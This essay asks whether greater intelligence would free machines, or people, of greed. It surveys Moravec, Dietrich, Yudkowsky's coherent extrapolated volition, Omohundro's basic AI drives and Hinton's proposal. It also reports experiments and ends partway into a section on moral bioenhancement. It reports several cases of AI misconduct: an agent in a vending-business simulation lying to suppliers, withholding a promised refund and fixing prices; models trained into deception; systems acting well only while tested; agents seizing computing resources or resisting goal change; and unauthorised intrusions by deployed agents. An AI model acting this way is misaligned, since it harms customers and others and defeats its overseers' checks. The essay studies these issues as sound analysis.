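Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to succeed humanity altogether and thought of them as its children. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, quotes his book *Mind Children*, where he described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but denied that this amounted to oblivion.

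Moravec's reasons were biological and economic. His later book *Robot*, in a passage Joy quotes, describes how marsupials flourished in South America until the isthmus of Panama rose and placental mammals arrived from the north. The newcomers had slightly more effective metabolisms and nervous systems, and they eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robots would do the same to people without attacking anyone. If a family can pay £10,000 a year for its land and energy, and a robotic company could earn £100,000 a year from the same resources, the company will outbid the family. Other robotic companies will then push the price higher still, until people cannot afford to live.

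Moravec thought governments could delay this, "perhaps for a long while", by taxing the robot industries to support humans in style and passing laws requiring the robots to be nice. But he expected the robots to win eventually.

Machines that compete so hard for matter, energy and space are unlikely to remedy greed. They might be driven by competition rather than greed, but the effect on the people they priced out would be nearly the same. Joy doubted that such machines would be our children in any sense.

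### Dietrich's case for better successors

The American philosopher Eric Dietrich argued in 2001 that people have a moral duty to replace themselves. *Homo sapiens 2.0*, his 2011 version of the argument, starts from an account of moral growth. A child learns that other people have fears, hopes and pains like her own, and then reasons that since she matters and they are like her, they matter too. Dietrich calls this step the Copernican turn, in which a moral person moves herself from the centre of the universe, as Copernicus moved the Earth. He adds that people are obliged to keep improving morally, but not at mathematics, because their moral failures harm others.

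He thinks humans cannot improve much further. Evolution gave them strong preferences for their kin, their own group and mating, and he traces child abuse, racism and rape to these preferences. He rejects the view that such behaviour comes from selfishness and pride that a good upbringing could overcome. If selfishness is inherent, he says, then evolution is responsible for it, and upbringing plainly hasn't worked. Machines would not have evolved this way. If people could build them with human intelligence and sympathy but without the evolved urges, they could carry on art and science, which he thinks are the human achievements most worth keeping. He says people should then build them and "exit, stage left".

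In *After the Humans are Gone*, written for a general audience in 2007, Dietrich adds the harm people do to other species. He cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species could be extinct within 100 years at current rates of destruction. He also answers the objection that perfectly rational machines would feel no wonder and so would create no art or profound science. He replies that they would still have plenty to wonder at in the unsolved problems of philosophy, such as why consciousness exists.

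The claim that humans have reached a moral limit is doubtful. Many scholars dispute Dietrich's evolutionary explanations, especially of rape. Even if he is right about where the urges come from, most people do not abuse children or commit rape, so evolution evidently leaves much room for self-control. His own example of slavery also counts against him. Whole societies considered it decent 150 years ago. Every country has since banned it, although it persists illegally, and human genes can't have changed much in that time.

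Dietrich accepts that intelligence alone does not produce concern for others, because there are plenty of intelligent evil people. This resembles what philosophers now call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. But his plan for building sympathy is circular, because he says that a machine would acquire sympathy by making the Copernican turn after already saying that sympathy is part of the turn.

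### Removing greed or removing humanity

Dietrich's proposal would not make anyone less greedy. It would end human greed only because no humans would be left, so it fails as a way to free people from greed.

Dietrich never promised to cure anyone, though. He wants the world to contain less cruelty and destruction, and it would if he is right about the machines. Someone who cares only about the total amount of harm might accept the exchange. But Dietrich's own account of morality makes it hard to accept. Most people hope to go on living, many hope to have grandchildren, and taking the Copernican turn means recognising that other people's hopes matter.

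The duty to build the machines also does not imply that humanity has a duty to disappear. Dietrich says his machines would not kill people, since they would be our moral superiors. If they were also far more capable than people, they could presumably protect other species and restrain violent humans while everyone else lived on. Rule by machine has its own problems, but it would give Dietrich most of what he wants without human extinction. On a milder view, machine successors are insurance, meant to preserve something of human value if climate change or a virus destroys humanity anyway. This view does not require humanity to disappear, but it does not address greed.

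The successors also might not stay unselfish. Suppose sympathetic machines make copies of themselves with small differences and compete for materials, as Moravec expected. The ones that take a little more than their share can make more copies, and their copies inherit the habit. After enough generations, natural selection could give the machines the traits that Dietrich wanted to leave behind. Dietrich expects some bad machines and says the others would have to deal with them, but that would require something like the police and courts that humans already have.

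People still debate whether humanity deserves to continue. Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now* (2026) connects this debate with doubts about "whether we are wise enough to keep ourselves in existence" and discusses a recent contribution by the philosopher Todd May.

### Heaven, Hell and Prevail

In *Radical Evolution* (2005), the journalist Joel Garreau sorted such forecasts into three scenarios. In Heaven, technology conquers disease and even wealth inequality. In Hell, technology spreads out of control and brings humanity to the edge of extinction. In Prevail, people muddle through, responding to each new danger in ways nobody could have predicted. Progress in this scenario depends more on the connections between people than on the power of their machines. Garreau's account of Prevail features Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality. Thompson writes in *A Prophetic Seer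 Potentiating Us in the Present* that Garreau favours Prevail and takes an optimistic view of human nature.

The third position is as old as the other two. Good left the outcome open in 1959 and said what people should do about it. Vinge compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and thought people could choose some of the starting conditions. When Joy described the merger with machines to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Moravec's taxes and Joy's treaties also belong here. If enforced, they would work on greedy people as well as generous ones, so this position doesn't require a change in human character.

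One weakness of Garreau's scenario is that muddling through takes time. Governments took decades to agree on limits for nuclear weapons. If an intelligence explosion lasts months, people will have few chances to respond, and the machine's initial goals will decide the outcome. If it lasts a generation, as Hillis's answer implies, muddling through becomes much more plausible. The scenario is also so broad that almost any future short of perfection or disaster would confirm it.

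Prevailing would not necessarily make people less greedy either. Garreau foresaw humanity dividing into the Enhanced, who use the new technologies on themselves, the Naturals, who refuse them, and the Rest, who cannot get them. If enhancement gives people an advantage over others, it becomes a positional good and one more thing to compete for.

Stratfor, a geopolitical forecasting company, later used Garreau's labels in an article describing how fashionable opinion among the technology elite had swung from Heaven to Hell within a few months. The company questioned whether these were the only two possible outcomes. Good's argument, which had never favoured either outcome, had not changed in those months.

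### The comparison with millennialism

People predicted paradise and ruin long before computers existed. In *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), James Hughes, a sociologist who advocates human enhancement, compared singularity forecasts with religious millennialism. Christian millennialists expect a thousand-year reign of peace. Premillennialists believe the world will get worse until Christ returns to begin it, while postmillennialists believe people will build the good society first and Christ will return afterwards. By this scheme, Gawdat is a premillennialist with AI in the place of Christ, and Kurzweil, who forecasts steady progress towards immortality, is closer to the postmillennialists.

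Hughes worried mainly that this way of thinking distorts judgement. It can make people too hopeful or too frightened, and can persuade them that the outcome is already fixed or that a chosen few will save everyone. He also thought it could be useful, because the prospect of catastrophe or salvation sometimes moves people to act when nothing else does.

The forecasters' own language supports the comparison. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and ended his paper with the physicist Freeman Dyson's definition of God. Moravec called the future "supernatural", and Joy described the dream of robotics as "restoring us to Eden".

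A forecast can resemble a religious prophecy and still be true. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors found a peaceful world state, much as catastrophe precedes a golden age in premillennial prophecy. Wells based the bombs on real physics, and real ones followed 31 years later. Nothing in physics supported the prediction of a peaceful world state, which did not come about.

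The comparison with religion is therefore a reason to check each part of a forecast separately. People can examine Good's intelligence explosion by asking whether each machine could design a better one and how quickly the gains would shrink. The prediction that the resulting minds would be free of greed, or would free people from it, needs its own argument. Believers most often give Gawdat's argument that sufficient intelligence brings goodness.

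## Whether greater intelligence makes a mind less greedy: the dispute since 2001

Gawdat argued that killing wastes energy and that a clever enough machine avoids waste. Others expect a much smarter mind to have a kinder character. Rafizadeh doubts that plenty will end greed in people but is more hopeful about machines. In another column from October 2026, he writes that the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest and most generous, and that a mind far beyond theirs might find cruelty and domination self-defeating. He claims only that this is plausible, since nobody has observed intelligence on that scale.

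He adds that he does not mean intelligence in the usual sense, and associates it with seeing other people's point of view and disliking needless suffering. This weakens the argument. If intelligence includes sympathy, a superintelligence is kind by definition, but a machine could surpass every human at engineering and strategy without being superintelligent in that sense.

Hall argues in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that people have become morally better because they have become smarter, so AIs that are smarter still should become better than people. He also expects them to be free of "our animal heritage". These are separate arguments, the first that intelligence produces goodness and the second that machines start without the vices evolution gave people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who later became one of the best-known pessimists about AI, gave up the first around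 2000 but kept the second.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In December 1998 Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued about this on a mailing list. Bostrom wrote that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that he saw no reason why this would become impossible above some level of intelligence. He thought a superintelligence would probably recognise good and bad, but would act on that knowledge only if it was altruistic enough. He therefore wanted its designers to build in strong moral drives.

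Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer", because any value that people wrote into the machine might go wrong in ways they had not foreseen. For example, a machine that placed great weight on human survival might keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to relieve their boredom. He thought programmers should tell the machine to look for correct answers instead of supplying them. He even said it would be immoral to ensure that the machines were kind to humans. So someone who trusts a superintelligence to find moral truth need not expect it to be kind.

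In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky later criticized his reasoning from that time. He had argued that if life has no meaning, every choice is equally good, so people can ignore that possibility when they decide what to do. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to find it, so they should build a superintelligence to find it for them. Even if the machine wiped them out, he reasoned, building it would not have been a mistake, because either their extinction was right or nothing is right.

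He came to think that the argument depended on an assumption he had never examined, that an argument able to move any mind at all would be the same thing as what humans mean by "right". *Could Anything Be Right?* argues against a related idea, that even an empty mind would see that it ought to think about morality. Thinking means carrying out a particular computation, and an empty mind would have no reason to expect better answers from that computation than from a Ouija board.

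By 2001 Yudkowsky had accepted that designers would have to make a machine benevolent, but in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he still thought the job was easier than it looked, because selfishness is a product of evolution. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so human instincts and emotions all developed around the person who has them. A young AI punched on the nose, he argued, would have to work out at some length what it meant for the punch to be aimed at itself. He described selfishness as "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away", so the AI's designers would have nothing to suppress.

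Yudkowsky made an exception that became important later. A machine with no instinct for revenge might still calculate that hitting back would serve its other goals. This did not worry him, because a machine that cared about people would hit back only when doing so helped them. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money and computers, but it is not reassuring if the machine's other goals are bad.

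Yudkowsky became much gloomier. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* recalls that in 2001 he had noticed the problem of making AI friendly but had not said "Stop". His organisation, the Singularity Institute, is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the expected outcome of building a superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction, partly because the machine would very likely pursue the wrong goals.

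### What people would want if they were better

Even an unselfish machine will serve greedy requests as readily as generous ones if it simply does what people ask. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it should instead act on what people would want under better conditions.

Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. He distinguished Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts, box B. The machine would apply this distinction to everyone and to much harder questions. It would model each person's mind in detail and predict what that person would want with more knowledge, more time to think, more experience of life among other people, and a character closer to the one they wish to have.

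The last condition deals with moral flaws. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he wants to protect others. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he really hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at his plan. The machine therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

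It then combines everyone's volitions. Yudkowsky did not want a simple majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. He also wanted people's volitions to be able to stop something more easily than they could make it happen. If the results were too chaotic, the machine was to shut down or call a programmer rather than guess. Even a clear result was only a start, since the machine would first use it to decide what should replace this process.

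This procedure could filter out greed in three ways. Suppose Fred owns 40 farms in a valley with 1,000 farmers and asks the machine for all the others. He may believe that owning the whole valley would content him. If the machine predicts that he would soon want the next valley too, a better-informed Fred might lose interest. Or he may be ashamed of his envy and wish he were rid of it, in which case the procedure would discount his greed as it did his hatred of Steve. Even if he is neither mistaken nor ashamed, the other 999 farmers want to keep their land. If all 1,000 want to own the valley, 999 people oppose each farmer's wish. Desires for positional goods generally fare badly under this procedure because people who want to be first obstruct one another.

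### Where greed might survive

Some people are proud of being greedy. If Fred admires ruthless men and wants to be like them, making him more like the person he wishes to be will make him worse. Yudkowsky thought that most people wish to be better, but he admitted he was relying on intuition, which he called "worthless reasoning".

Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if only 20 per cent of humanity cared about being nice. The selfish 80 per cent would not vote to harm themselves, but they might vote to let people do whatever they like with their own computing power, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. They might also exclude the other 20 per cent from the procedure, or arrange for them to become selfish. He called this "a real possibility" and refused to rule it out, saying that a programmer who fixed the result in advance would be taking over the world.

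He did allow some safeguards. The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, who would see the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. They could switch the machine off before its start became irrevocable, but they could not steer it. If the judge rejected the first version, they could try perhaps two others. Choosing among three versions gives the programmers about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future. Someone who could choose among a million versions would have about 20 bits, and could probably find one that suited him.

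The procedure also has no good defence against greed that everybody shares. It starts by consulting only living humans, who decide whether chimpanzees should count. The 1,000 farmers would block one another's claims to the valley, but they might all agree to drain the marsh beyond it. The herons in the marsh have no vote, so their future depends on how much the farmers would care about them if the farmers were wiser.

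*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises another difficulty. It compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to hunt well and become chief, with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle. Different educations change what people want in different ways. As the hunter-gatherer learned more, his wish to be chief might fade, or it might turn into a wish to run a company. If both are possible, the machine's prediction of what he would want depends on what it teaches its model of him first. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to keep options open where its predictions diverged, but this would help only if it detected the divergence.

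Nothing in the proposal obliges a greedy builder to use it. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world, and answered that nobody else has a reason to listen to him. To find a fair rule, Yudkowsky asked what advice he would give terrorists who were building a superintelligence and honestly feared making a mistake, and he took that advice himself. This might persuade people who doubt their own wisdom, but Dennis doesn't doubt his, and he may not need anyone else's agreement if he owns the computers.

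Even if everything worked, Fred would still want the other farms the next morning. The machine would act on what an improved Fred would want, but it would not improve the real Fred. Yudkowsky hoped the machine would give people a safe period to grow up on their own.

### Computers for a theorem

Yudkowsky suggested in 2001 that a machine with no evolved selfishness would have no greed. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to doubt this. He argued that a capable system would try to improve itself, protect its goals from change, avoid damage and acquire resources, because doing so makes almost any goal easier to achieve. As a result, a system with harmless goals can still behave harmfully.

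His example, which he develops in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) on his website, Self-Aware Systems, is a robot built to play chess. The robot would play better with more computing power, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It would therefore have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also want these resources soon, so that it could use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first.

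In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom split the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence does not determine its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, including resources and self-preservation. Together, the theses imply that a superintelligence might care only about proving theorems and still might take everybody's computers to help it do so.

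The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build computers. To see the reasoning on a smaller scale, suppose an agent's only goal is to prove a certain theorem. It has a 90 per cent chance of success with the computers it has, and a 99 per cent chance with ten times as many. If a proof is worth 100 points, the extra computers raise its expected score from 90 to 99, so it tries to get them.

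It would not stop there. Suppose each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining chance of failure by 90%. The table gives the agent's expected score if its goal ignores the cost of the extra computers, and if it deducts a tenth of a point for each additional allotment.

| Computers, as a multiple of the first allotment | Chance of a proof | Score if cost is ignored | Score if cost counts |
|---|---|---|---|
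| 1 | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 99% | 99 | 98.1 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 99.9 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 99.99 | 0.09 |

An agent that ignores the cost of computers always gains from having more, because its chance of failure never quite reaches zero. Of these four options, an agent that takes the cost into account does best with ten allotments. If the penalty for each additional allotment were more than one point, this agent would keep to the first, because nine more would gain it only 9 points and the penalties would total more than 9.

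The agent that ignores cost looks greedy because it always wants more and is never satisfied. But it doesn't want to be rich or to have more than anyone else. If someone handed it a correct proof, it would have no further use for the computers, except perhaps to check the proof, whereas a greedy person would keep them. The remedy also differs, because the agent needs a better goal and has no vice to overcome.

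Writing the better goal is harder than the table suggests. The designers have to include the right harms and expenses. An agent whose goal accounts for the price of electricity but not for harm to a hospital's patients could still take over the hospital's computers. Designers could instead tell the agent to stop once it is 90 per cent sure of success, but it might then seek more computers to make certain that its estimate was correct.

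Omohundro's list also helps to answer Gawdat. Omohundro expects AIs to use resources efficiently as well as to acquire them, so he and Gawdat agree that an advanced machine would avoid waste. But what counts as waste depends on the machine's goal. If its only goal is to prove theorems, electricity that heats people's homes is wasted. Such a machine might consider it wasteful to use explosives on people and still leave them without power.

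Critics found this far-fetched. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Utrecht University blog post, rejected the idea that for such systems the goal will always justify the means. Ordinary chess programs have never tried to acquire money or other resources outside the game, because they consider only positions on the board and can only choose a move. Omohundro's argument applies to systems that understand the wider world and can act in it. Such systems hardly existed in 2008 but are common now.

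The argument also applies less to weak systems than to strong ones. Robbing a bank to pay for chess lessons is a poor plan for a robot if the police will then switch it off, so a robot that people can punish may do better by earning the money. As with Vinge's worry about retaliation, this restraint disappears once nobody can punish the robot.

### Whether a machine would discover moral truth

Many philosophers are moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, and change its goals to match them.

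An example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit supports them. A man cares about his own pleasure and pain in the normal way, except when they will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day, and he makes no logical error. Yet most people would call him irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to ignore pain. If reasoning can show that a final goal is flawed, a being that reasons far better should find more such flaws.

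A realist could argue that greed involves a mistake. A greedy person thinks it matters enormously that a thing is his, when he is only one person among billions. A superintelligence with no attachment to any of those people might see the mistake at once. Dietrich thought children reason in a similar way when they learn that other people matter too.

Some philosophers would not accept the comparison. Fred feels his own toothache, and this seems a better reason for special concern than the fact that it is Tuesday. But even if greed is a mistake, the machine would still need a reason to correct it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom accepted that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily do it better than humans. He still held that its designers would have to choose its original motives.

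*Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) begins with the evidence for a link between intelligence and morality. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Most leading researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, while much of the population did not. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see through him.

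The example is weaker than it looks. Many of those scientists left because the Nazis had dismissed them for being Jewish, so their departure is little evidence of their moral insight. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, supported Hitler enthusiastically. All of these people also had human emotions and a human upbringing, which a superintelligence might lack.

In his main reply, Dung asks what reason a machine would have to change its goals, even if it understood morality and could reconsider them. Suppose a footballer's only goal is for his team to win. If he adopted a different goal, he might join the other side, which would make his present team less likely to win. His current goal therefore gives him a reason not to change it. Similarly, a machine that cares only about theorems could understand that it should care about people, but also see that doing so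 would leave it with fewer computers for theorems.

Realists often add that moral judgements motivate by their nature, so nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. Dung rejects this as an objection to orthogonality. At most, it would mean that a machine without that reluctance was not really making moral judgements. The machine could still predict which acts people would call wrong and use the prediction to hide those acts.

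Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whom Dung also discusses, point out that humans reconsider whether their goals are reasonable, and see no reason why a superintelligence could not. This objection has some force. People can criticise one desire because they have many others to judge it by, and a machine that learned from human writing may also end up with many half-formed goals rather than a single clear one. If so, it might reflect and change, and Dung's footballer would be a poor model for it. But its conclusions would depend on the goals it started with, and reflection could strengthen a bad goal as well as a good one.

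Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that to have ethics of its own, an AI would have to derive its own moral principles, intend to act on them, and revise them when they conflicted. Lu thinks that present language models fail these conditions because they produce moral sentences by predicting text and following their training. He compares them to Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using rules its programmers had supplied. An AI with its own ethics would be more like AlphaGo, which defeated top Go players and found strategies that professionals then studied. People might learn from such an AI too.

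That is roughly what the realists hope for, but success is harder to measure in ethics than in Go. MIRI recounts that a later version of the program, AlphaGo Zero, took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human. It could do so because every game ended in a win or a loss. Nobody has a comparable way to score moral choices, so whoever trains the machine has to decide what counts as a moral success, and the machine will learn that person's answer.

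### A mind without ancestors, or with a mother's instincts

The other half of the old hope, that machines need not inherit the drives evolution gave people, has held up better. Rafizadeh thinks so too, like Vinge and Dietrich, and he suspects that people project their own desire for power onto machines. An AI has never been hungry and has no children to feed. It has no rank to defend, so it has no obvious reason to care whether anyone else has more.

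This is a good argument against expecting greed in the strict sense from a machine that someone designs from scratch. It doesn't apply to the agent in the theorem example, which seeks computers because they are useful. It also fits modern AI less well than the machines Yudkowsky imagined in 2001. Companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, including writing about ambition, bargaining and revenge. They then adjust the models repeatedly and keep the changes that score best. Training isn't natural selection, but it can favour selfish conduct if that conduct scores well.

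Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, takes instrumental convergence seriously. In August 2025 he said that capable AI agents would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He doubted that people could keep a much cleverer machine submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He therefore proposed, as Rafizadeh also reports, building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would value human well-being even when humans were far less capable.

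Hinton's proposal assumes that intelligence alone will not make a machine kind, and is meant to supply the missing motive. It has an advantage over rules, because a mother who loves her child doesn't look for loopholes in her duty to care for it. By Dung's reasoning, a caring machine would also resist becoming uncaring if its motive were strong enough, just as a ruthless one would resist becoming kind.

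Nobody yet knows how to build such an instinct reliably, and Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do it either. Yudkowsky warned in his 2004 paper that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and that a machine with only a few of them would ignore everything the rest protect. A machine that had a mother's wish to keep her child safe, but no respect for liberty, might never let anyone leave the house. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, while humans would always be less capable than the machine.

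Maternal love is also partial. Mothers usually put their own children first, and some will cheat or fight to get them into the best school. Dietrich blamed much human cruelty on this preference for kin and wanted machines without it. The preference might do no harm among people if Hinton's machine regarded all of humanity as its child, but if it regarded its owner or its country that way, it could be greedier on their behalf than they would dare to be.

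### How today's systems behave

Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado of Carnegie Mellon University tested some of these ideas on working AI systems in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). In one of their games, a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two players, each player receives 100 points and can keep them or put them all into a common pool. The experimenters double the pool and divide it equally among everyone. With four players, each ends up with 200 points if all contribute. But a player gets back only 50 of the 100 points he puts in, so he always does better by keeping them.

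OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials, while OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, contributed in 20 per cent. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o to reason through five or six steps first, it contributed about half as often. Across six games of cooperation and punishment, the reasoning models cooperated less and did less to punish players who took advantage of others. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

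These results count against the idea that greater intelligence automatically makes a model more generous, but they do not show that o1 was greedy. It had no use for the points, and it may have treated the game as a textbook problem whose standard answer is to keep them. GPT-4o's choices may not reflect greater generosity either, since it could have been reproducing the friendly tone of its training.

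*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), an earlier study, suggests the opposite. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had groups of AI agents share resources such as a lake full of fish. If the agents took too much, the fish died out and everyone lost. Only the most capable models managed to keep a resource going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of cases. The models did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. The two studies are compatible, because a player with foresight can see that overfishing will ruin him too, whereas in a single round of the points game he can see only that he can profit at the others' expense.

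Simulated businesses present temptations closer to those of real life. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created Vending-Bench, in which a model runs an imaginary vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, sets prices and answers complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000, compared with about $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader.

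Claude had earned some of this dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing businesses, it organised a price-fixing agreement. It was partly following orders, because Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It also showed signs of knowing that the business was a simulation. A person who cheated in a board game under the same instructions might be honest at work. Still, an employer who gave a real agent the same order would have reason to worry about how the agent would interpret it.

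Training can produce this kind of conduct even when the instructions forbid it. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou of Stanford University had two small open models compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. Another AI played the audience members and chose the messages it preferred. The researchers then trained the models on the results, which taught them to write more of what won.

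In the best-known results, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing. A 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5 per cent rise in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so a large one can start from a low level, and a simulated audience may be easier to fool than a real one.

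The experiment matters most for the argument about evolution. The models had no desire for money or office, but their training rewarded them for winning, and misleading people sometimes helped them win. A machine could start without the habits that competition bred into humans and still acquire similar ones from the market where its owner uses it. Competition between laboratories makes that more likely.

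In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents outside the laboratory in which AI agents took actions nobody had authorised, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers.

### From these tests to a superintelligence

The tests support the orthogonality thesis at the levels of ability reached so far. El and Zou made their models more deceptive without much changing their intelligence. Li and Shirado changed how often GPT-4o shared by changing how it reasoned. If intelligence fixed a system's goals, such changes should be harder to make. Companies can presumably also train models to be more generous, which favors Hinton's proposal but counts against the expectation that generosity will develop unaided.

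Tests of current AI systems are weaker evidence of how a far more capable system would behave. A system that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, and cleverer systems will probably recognise tests more often. Small samples are also a problem. If an agent behaves honestly in 300 independent trials, its true rate of dishonesty could still plausibly be as high as about 1 per cent, or 10,000 dishonest acts in a million tasks. That estimate holds only if the trials resemble the real tasks, and no trial today gives an agent the chance to take over the world's computers.

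Researchers could test this better by giving several generations of models the same game and instructions, with real consequences for someone else, and seeing whether the newer models share more. A steady rise in sharing would be some evidence for Rafizadeh's hope, but companies also train newer models to behave better, so it would be difficult to tell whether intelligence or training caused the rise.

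A determined moral realist could dismiss any result, because none of these systems is a superintelligence and minds might become less greedy only at a much higher level of intelligence. Nobody can refute that before a superintelligence exists. In the 1998 exchange with Bostrom, Yudkowsky wrote that there would be a real problem if superintelligent beings were not bound by morality, but that he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

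## Changing moral character with drugs and genes: the debate since 2008

A well-meaning superintelligence might refuse to give Fred his neighbours' farms, but he would still want them. Since 2008 philosophers have debated whether to change what people like Fred want, using drugs, brain stimulation or genetics. They write mostly about altruism, fairness and violence and seldom mention greed by name, but treating greed would raise much the same problems.

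### Persson and Savulescu's case for urgency

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that humanity urgently needs better morals and should look for biological ways to get them. Their 2011 paper *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* defends the argument against the British bioethicist John Harris.

Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that harming people is easier than helping them to the same extent. A driver in a city could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but she may never get the chance to save that many. Harris had objected that a vaccine can save as many lives as the disease would have taken. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the World Health Organization eradicated it in ten years. Persson and Savulescu reply that the campaign had to reach every country, whereas somebody with a stock of the virus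 could start a new epidemic from the world's major airports. A killer can also choose among many diseases and weapons, so the people trying to stop him have to guard against all of them.

In the mid-twentieth century, a few states acquired the means to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will have such means this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, cyberterrorism or AI.

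Persson and Savulescu think human moral psychology has not kept up with technology because it evolved in small groups with simple tools. People care most about their family and friends, the near future and victims they can see. Moral education helps, but people often know what is right and fail to do it, and morals have improved far less than technology since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. Persson and Savulescu also think altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble each other in both traits. They conclude that scientists should look for biological ways to strengthen them, but admit that such techniques "are not imminent" and might well come too late.

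The conclusion is hard to reach from the danger they describe. Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilisation if he could. If 1,000 people have the means, the chance that they include such a person is about one in 1,000. If 10 million people have the means, about ten of them would use it. A treatment that reformed 90 per cent of those ten would still leave one, who might be enough. Returning the danger to its earlier level would require reforming 99.99 per cent of such people, and they are probably the least willing to take the treatment, so controls on the weapons look more promising.

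The argument works better for harms that can be reduced only if millions of people cooperate, such as climate change and global poverty. A modest increase in the average person's concern for strangers could do some good even if many people refused treatment. Greed is also more relevant to these harms, because some of the people who resist sharing wealth may be greedy, whereas a terrorist who wants to end the world isn't. Many others will resist out of ordinary self-interest, and a cure for greed would not change how they vote.

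### Douglas's pill and Walker's genes

In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) set himself the easier task of refuting the view that it is always wrong for healthy people to improve themselves by biomedical means. By his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that she can reasonably expect to give her better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had.

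People disagree about which motives are good, so Douglas looked for changes that would count as improvements under almost any moral theory. He suggested weakening what he called counter-moral emotions, such as an aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse towards violence. These are usually bad motives, and they also interfere with sympathy and clear reasoning. Greed might qualify too, since it can distort people's judgement of what they deserve.

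He then imagined a man called Smith, who will have some bad motives unless he takes a pill. The pill would improve his motives by weakening certain emotions. It has no side effects, and Smith is free to refuse it. Douglas argued that taking it would probably be morally permissible for Smith. He left open whether anyone should develop such pills or whether governments should permit them, because people might also use the technology to become more selfish.

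Douglas considered the objection that a reformed man invites others to exploit him. In his example, two fishermen, Jim and Sam, agree to limit their catches so that the fish stock can recover. Neither can see what the other catches, but each knows the other's motives. Both are self-interested, but they value the future stock slightly differently, so they score the outcomes differently.

| | Partner keeps to the quota | Partner overfishes |
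|---|---|---|
| Jim keeps to the quota | 10 | 5 |
| Jim overfishes | 11 | 1 |
| Sam keeps to the quota | 10 | 1 |
| Sam overfishes | 9 | 5 |

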